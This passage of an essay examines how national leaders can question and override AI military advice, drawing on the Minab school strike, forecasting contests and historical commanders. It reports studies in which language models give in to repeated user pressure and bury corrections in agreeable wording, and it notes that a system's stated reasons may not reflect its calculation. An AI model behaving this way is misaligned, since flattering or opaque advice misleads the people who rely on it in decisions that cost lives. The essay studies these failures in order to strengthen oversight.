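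In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who runs war games at Stanford, told him that bad intelligence officers had always left out where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. If CNN's account is right, the analyst trusted the chatbot too much, but other officials caught the error by asking what the claim was based on. Schuler does not name any political leader who saw the report.

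### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that an American strike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children. Other counts go as high as 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

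The Pentagon had neither publicly accepted responsibility nor released its findings by 8 October, when members of Congress complained about this in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026). When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked in March whether AI had played a part, Hegseth's office referred the question to Central Command, which declined to comment. Senior officials have confirmed that the military used Maven in the campaign, but accounts of what it did at Minab come only from unnamed people.

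They agree that the military was using old information. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the site several times without updating its entry.

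Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. In March officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected ordinary human error. A week later Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported much the same from former officers and people familiar with the campaign. He added that software comparing old and new satellite images, or an internet search, could have caught the mistake. But people involved in the military's internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

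Both accounts could be true. Maven may have repeated an error that people had left in the database, and officers may then have taken its recommendation as a sign that someone had checked the site. Bloomberg's sources probably deserve more weight on this point, because they took part in the review and spoke after it had examined the strike for months. But they are anonymous, and officials on either side may want to protect a programme or a colleague.

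It is also uncertain whether the school would have survived without Maven. According to Albergotti, the compound had probably been on an American target list that people had compiled over decades, so a slower staff using the same database might have chosen it too. But Maven cut the work of drawing up target lists from hours to minutes and helped American forces strike about 1,000 targets on the first day, which left less time to examine each one and made mistakes more likely to get through. Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether Central Command did an optional check of the underlying intelligence. Bloomberg reported that the specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. The letter to Hegseth said that officials had reportedly cut their staff at Central Command from more than ten people to one full-time person.

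David Petraeus, the retired general who commanded the surge in Iraq, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike. Bloomberg's sources do not dispute that, but they say the people making such decisions trusted Maven too much, which human approval does not rule out. According to Keating, Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

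### Too much trust and too little

Most of the recorded failures from 2025 and 2026 involved too much trust in AI advice. This does not prove that overtrust is more common than undertrust, because journalists seldom hear about it when an officer wrongly ignores a good recommendation and, for example, leaves an enemy radar standing for another day.

In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was right to distrust a computer that reported an American missile launch. He judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack.

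Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, and the crew of the *Vincennes* were military personnel, not civilian leaders. None of the events of 2025 and 2026 involved a national leader overruling AI advice. Trump's order against Claude came closest, but he objected to the supplier, not to anything the software had recommended. A leader could also reject a plan without ever learning that AI had helped to write it.

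## What the cases imply for a leader who contests AI advice

A politician who overrules a general can usually say that it was one opinion against another. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, argued that AI would weaken this defence. He expected software to search war games, simulations and past campaigns, removing some of the false assumptions behind military advice and bringing it "closer to verifiable fact". He thought the advice would still sometimes be wrong, but would beat human judgement often enough for the public to trust it.

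General McChrystal's 2009 request for more troops in Afghanistan put heavy pressure on Obama. Echevarria asks readers to imagine the same request backed by a respected analytics firm and its database of past counterinsurgency campaigns. Obama would still have had the legal right to refuse. But leaders in that position might end up "tacitly deferring to military advice", because they would gain little by contradicting it and could lose office if they were wrong. Americans also tend to think more highly of their officers than of their politicians.

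Leaders could buy their own analyses, and Echevarria predicts an arms race in which each side tries to outdo the other's analyses. The company with the best record would become the "Harvard of strategic analytics" and a third party to Cohen's unequal dialogue. Echevarria also asks whether soldiers should then have some veto over policy.

Echevarria called his article speculative. His main example of useful analytics is West Point's football team, which consults its data when deciding whether to gamble on fourth down. The example is weak because a team faces that choice many times a season under the same rules, while a government may decide how to occupy a country only once in a generation.

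Some evidence also suggests that leaders will be less docile than Echevarria feared. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) cites a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to question AI recommendations. Brooks had already suggested, in *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* (War on the Rocks), that civilians might discount advice they could not understand or look for "inanimate strategic counselors" of their own. But the simulation's players risked nothing by slowing down, while Echevarria was writing about politicians who fear for their jobs.

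### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI makes people more important in war. As Georgia Tech explains their argument, a decision needs data, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about what to do given one's goals and values, and an action. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. For example, AI might forecast that the enemy will take a town within ten days, but people still have to judge how many lives the town is worth.

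Denzel (2026), a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, reaches a similar view from experience in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*. His team used language models to describe the headquarters' purpose. The models kept producing tidy frameworks, each of which favored one of the headquarters' roles at the expense of another. He concludes that somebody in authority has to set priorities, because they are not in the data.

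M.L.R. Smith's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) leaves open whether AI might eventually exercise strategic judgement itself. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (2026) that designers can already build political choices into a system without commanders noticing. The line between prediction and judgement therefore has much the same weakness as Huntington's line between military and political matters.

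Other writers doubt that human judgement deserves so much respect. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, in War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that even crude statistical formulas matched or beat expert judgement. They also cite Daniel Kahneman's view that experts develop reliable intuition only in a predictable environment, with repeated practice and prompt feedback. War seldom provides any of these. Hill and Gerras want researchers to treat human superiority as a theory to test, but they don't tell leaders to defer to machines. The lack of feedback that keeps generals from learning also makes it hard for anyone else to check the software's advice.

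Forecasting contests offer better feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores dated from 2024, though the company has a commercial interest in human forecasters.

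The objection does not apply to the contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), because people and AI systems competed in the same season. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

A leader without that kind of training should therefore usually trust a good system's probability over a hunch. But forecasting contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, and a leader choosing between two orders needs to know what would happen under each. Only the forecast for the order actually given can be checked against the outcome.

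Thomas A. Smith, a law professor, considers machine advice that is better than an official's own judgment. In Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), he argues that the official may be right to defer each time and still lose the ability to judge, especially if the institution asks for reasons only from people who depart from the recommendation. He wants judges who use a machine's analysis to adopt it as their own and not merely sign it. A president who sends soldiers to die based on such an analysis arguably has at least as strong a duty to them to do the same.

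### Fisher's silence

Nobody has studied how a national leader argues with an AI adviser during a war, so any comparison with the historical cases is an inference. Admiral Fisher kept his doubts about the Dardanelles from the War Council because nobody asked for them. An AI adviser has no career to protect, but its answers may not state objections plainly either. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that language models often answered false statements ambiguously, with the correction buried in agreeable wording, and that the phrasing was related to how well people corrected their beliefs. The admirals' support for the naval attack was similar, because it depended on a condition the ministers never properly heard.

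Unlike a military adviser, an AI system can be asked for the case against its own recommendation as often as anyone likes, without the risk of embarrassing someone in front of the Cabinet. The answer may be less useful than it looks, since Hill and Blair warn that the reasons a system gives can have little to do with the calculation behind its advice. The person asking will also usually be a staff officer rather than the leader. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, point out that AI systems filter the options that reach commanders, and a leader cannot ask about an option that was removed at a lower headquarters. It would be safer to include the main objections and the discarded options in every briefing, whether or not the leader asks for them.

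### Literal obedience

German officers made Hitler's halt order less destructive by softening it or withdrawing without permission. Payne (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, notes that some people see technology as a threat to mission command. Brooks imagines a commander telling an AI-enabled system to "protect the force", which would bypass the junior commanders who now work out how to do it. An army of such machines, given Hitler's order, would probably have held its position until the Russians destroyed it.

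This concerns AI that carries out orders more than AI that gives advice, and designers could presumably make a machine report that an order no longer fits the situation. Disobedience was unreliable protection anyway, as the gap Guderian left beside the Fourth Army showed. It is also a bad safeguard for a democracy. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) argue in *Who Checks the President?* that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public, rather than the military, should check contentious policies. A leader who wants protection from his own bad orders can state in them when the commander may stop obeying.

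### Choosing targets from the capital

Johnson often waited days or weeks for a target proposal to reach his lunch table. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes Agent Network, a Pentagon system launched in June 2026 that turns live intelligence into options for commanders within seconds. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI tool took less than a minute to produce plans that assessors rated 97 per cent viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and their plans were rated 48 per cent viable. The vendor had cleaned up the data first, so the tool would probably do worse in a real headquarters.

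A president with such a system could easily be tempted to use it. He might also be better placed than Johnson was, because he could see the weather over the target. Some decisions that were overreach in 1965 could become reasonable supervision if the leader knew as much as the commander. But a system can combine a live picture with old records, as apparently happened at Minab, and people who know the area are the most likely to notice that the records are out of date.

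With hundreds of targets a day, a leader would have to control the bombing through rules, such as which places are off limits and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. These rules would resemble the zones Johnson closed to bombing more than the decisions he made about individual targets at his lunches. Setting them is mostly a political leader's business.

### Track records

Stalin trusted Zhukov and Vasilevsky more after they had been right several times, and Zhukov was the same man before Kursk as when Stalin dismissed him in 1941. An AI adviser, however, may change between crises. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) notes that states are responsible for military action but increasingly rely on commercial companies for their models. A company can update a model, or a government can change suppliers, as Trump ordered just before the war with Iran. The new model may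 be better, but it did not make the forecasts that earned the old one its reputation.

Even if a model has not changed, its record might come from the wrong tasks. Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to performance in combat, because war is rare, unpredictable and not governed by the rule of law.

A leader has one advantage over Stalin, who could not test a new general by having him refight the battles of 1942. Testers can run a new model on hundreds of old problems before anyone relies on it, provided the answers were not in its training data. Old results can also make leaders too suspicious of AI. Anyone who still judged AI forecasters by their mid-2025 results a year later would have badly underrated them.

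### Holding a position under pressure

Churchill's questioning worked because Alanbrooke would not change his mind just to please him. Language models are less dependable. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had users push a wrong answer or a debatable opinion three times on eight models with their reasoning switched off. The models ended up agreeing in 1.3 per cent of conversations about established facts, 29.7 per cent of those about puzzles that took many clues to check, and 77 per cent of those about personal choices. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than repeating the claim. These results suggest that if Churchill had been questioning a model, his persistence would have been more dangerous than his eloquence, because repetition alone could have won its agreement.

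The question of whether a brigade can hold a town for two weeks is more like a hard puzzle than an established fact, so a leader who keeps insisting on a particular answer may well get the AI to agree. *SPINE* (2026) suggests that one reason is that developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but give them no equivalent training in defending a correct fact against a persistent questioner.

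Studies disagree about whether questioning does more good than harm. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, and *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made correct answers wrong without correcting wrong ones. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had room to finish reasoning, challenges corrected more answers than they made wrong. Room to reason may explain much of the disagreement, and this fits Yang and colleagues' results. Two of their models gave in on 19.2 and 12.5 per cent of the hard puzzles, but on none when run again at maximum reasoning.

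Yang and colleagues advise users to state the question without their preferred answer, and to ask for evidence on open questions. Churchill did the opposite when he asked Carden about forcing the Dardanelles and added that the result would justify severe loss. A modern leader can also have an aide ask the question again in a new session, with no trace of what the leader wants. Churchill could not do that with Alanbrooke, who already knew his wishes. But a leader doesn't have to worry that software will resign, as Churchill did with his chiefs.

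### Logs and memoirs

After the Second World War, Halder edited his diary and helped decide which German studies the Americans received. A log of AI advice that records the time of each question and answer would be harder to revise afterwards if someone independent kept it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend such command records, and audits in which commanders explain their reasoning.

Complete logs could also correct the bias towards famous overrides, because historians would have records of the cases in which a leader accepted bad advice and everybody kept quiet about it.

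Officials would read the logs before historians did. Echevarria expects analytics to feature in the hearings and courts-martial after a defeat, where some commanders would be blamed for ignoring the software and others for not knowing when to ignore it. If only overrides require an explanation, as Thomas Smith fears, a cautious leader will avoid them. An institution that wants honest records should also ask leaders to explain why they accept a recommendation. It should decide who can release the logs, too, because the government that fought the war will often want to keep them secret, as the British government did with the evidence on the Dardanelles.

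### A disputed withdrawal

Suppose a small country is fighting an invasion, and 4,000 of its soldiers hold Orlen, an invented town on the far side of a river with two bridges. The army's AI planning system recommends withdrawing at once, and the commanding general agrees. The system estimates a 65 per cent chance that the enemy will destroy both bridges within twelve days. If the army stays, it would lose about 2,000 soldiers if the bridges are destroyed and 150 if they survive. If it withdraws now, it would lose 100. The president wants to stay because ceasefire talks open in twelve days.

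She first has her staff ask the system to compare holding the town with leaving it, without telling it which she prefers, and to list its assumptions. They find that the estimate depends heavily on one eleven-day-old report that the enemy has received new missiles. They also find that the system ranks plans by the soldiers and equipment they save, and gives the town no value. Someone made that political choice when setting up the software, probably without realizing it was political.

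She then orders a second analysis from officers who have not seen the first. They use another company's model and work from the original intelligence. Hill and Blair recommend a similar check, which they compare to artillery crews calculating firing data independently, and they want people to step in when the systems disagree.

Agreement between AI systems can be misleading if they share a model or a source. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, and they answered 7 and 8.8 per cent. The similar answers are reassuring only if the forecasters did not make the same mistake. In Orlen, the second team finds that the missile report was false and puts the risk to the bridges at 45 per cent without it.

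Finally, the president asks what would change the recommendation. The general says two air defence batteries from the capital would help, and the staff redo the calculations.

| | Chance of losing both bridges | Expected losses if the army stays |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 65% | about 1,350 |
| Without the false report | 45% | about 980 |
| With two more batteries | 25% | about 610 |

The last figure is a quarter of 2,000 plus three-quarters of 150. Her questions have more than halved the expected losses from staying, but they are still about six times the losses from leaving, so the general is right on military grounds.

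The president overrides him anyway. Under the draft ceasefire, each side will keep the ground it holds when the talks open. The enemy has expelled the inhabitants of every town it has taken, and 9,000 people live in Orlen. She accepts the 25 per cent estimate, sends the batteries even though this leaves the capital less safe, and orders the general to hold for twelve days. He may withdraw earlier, without asking her, if he loses one bridge. She records her reasons and he records his objection.

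This is a legitimate override even if it ends with 2,000 soldiers dead or captured, because she is deciding what the town is worth and has not invented a lower risk estimate to make the decision easier. If she had told the general that the enemy was close to collapse and the real risk was 5 per cent, she would have done what Hitler did in December 1941.

On the fourth night, she watches live drone video and sees enemy soldiers near a cement works. The system ranks three positions for the platoon guarding the eastern bridge, and she overreaches by telephoning an order to move it to the first. The captain on the spot had seen the same ranking and rejected that position because his engineers had mined the road to it that afternoon. Nobody had yet entered the mines in the database.
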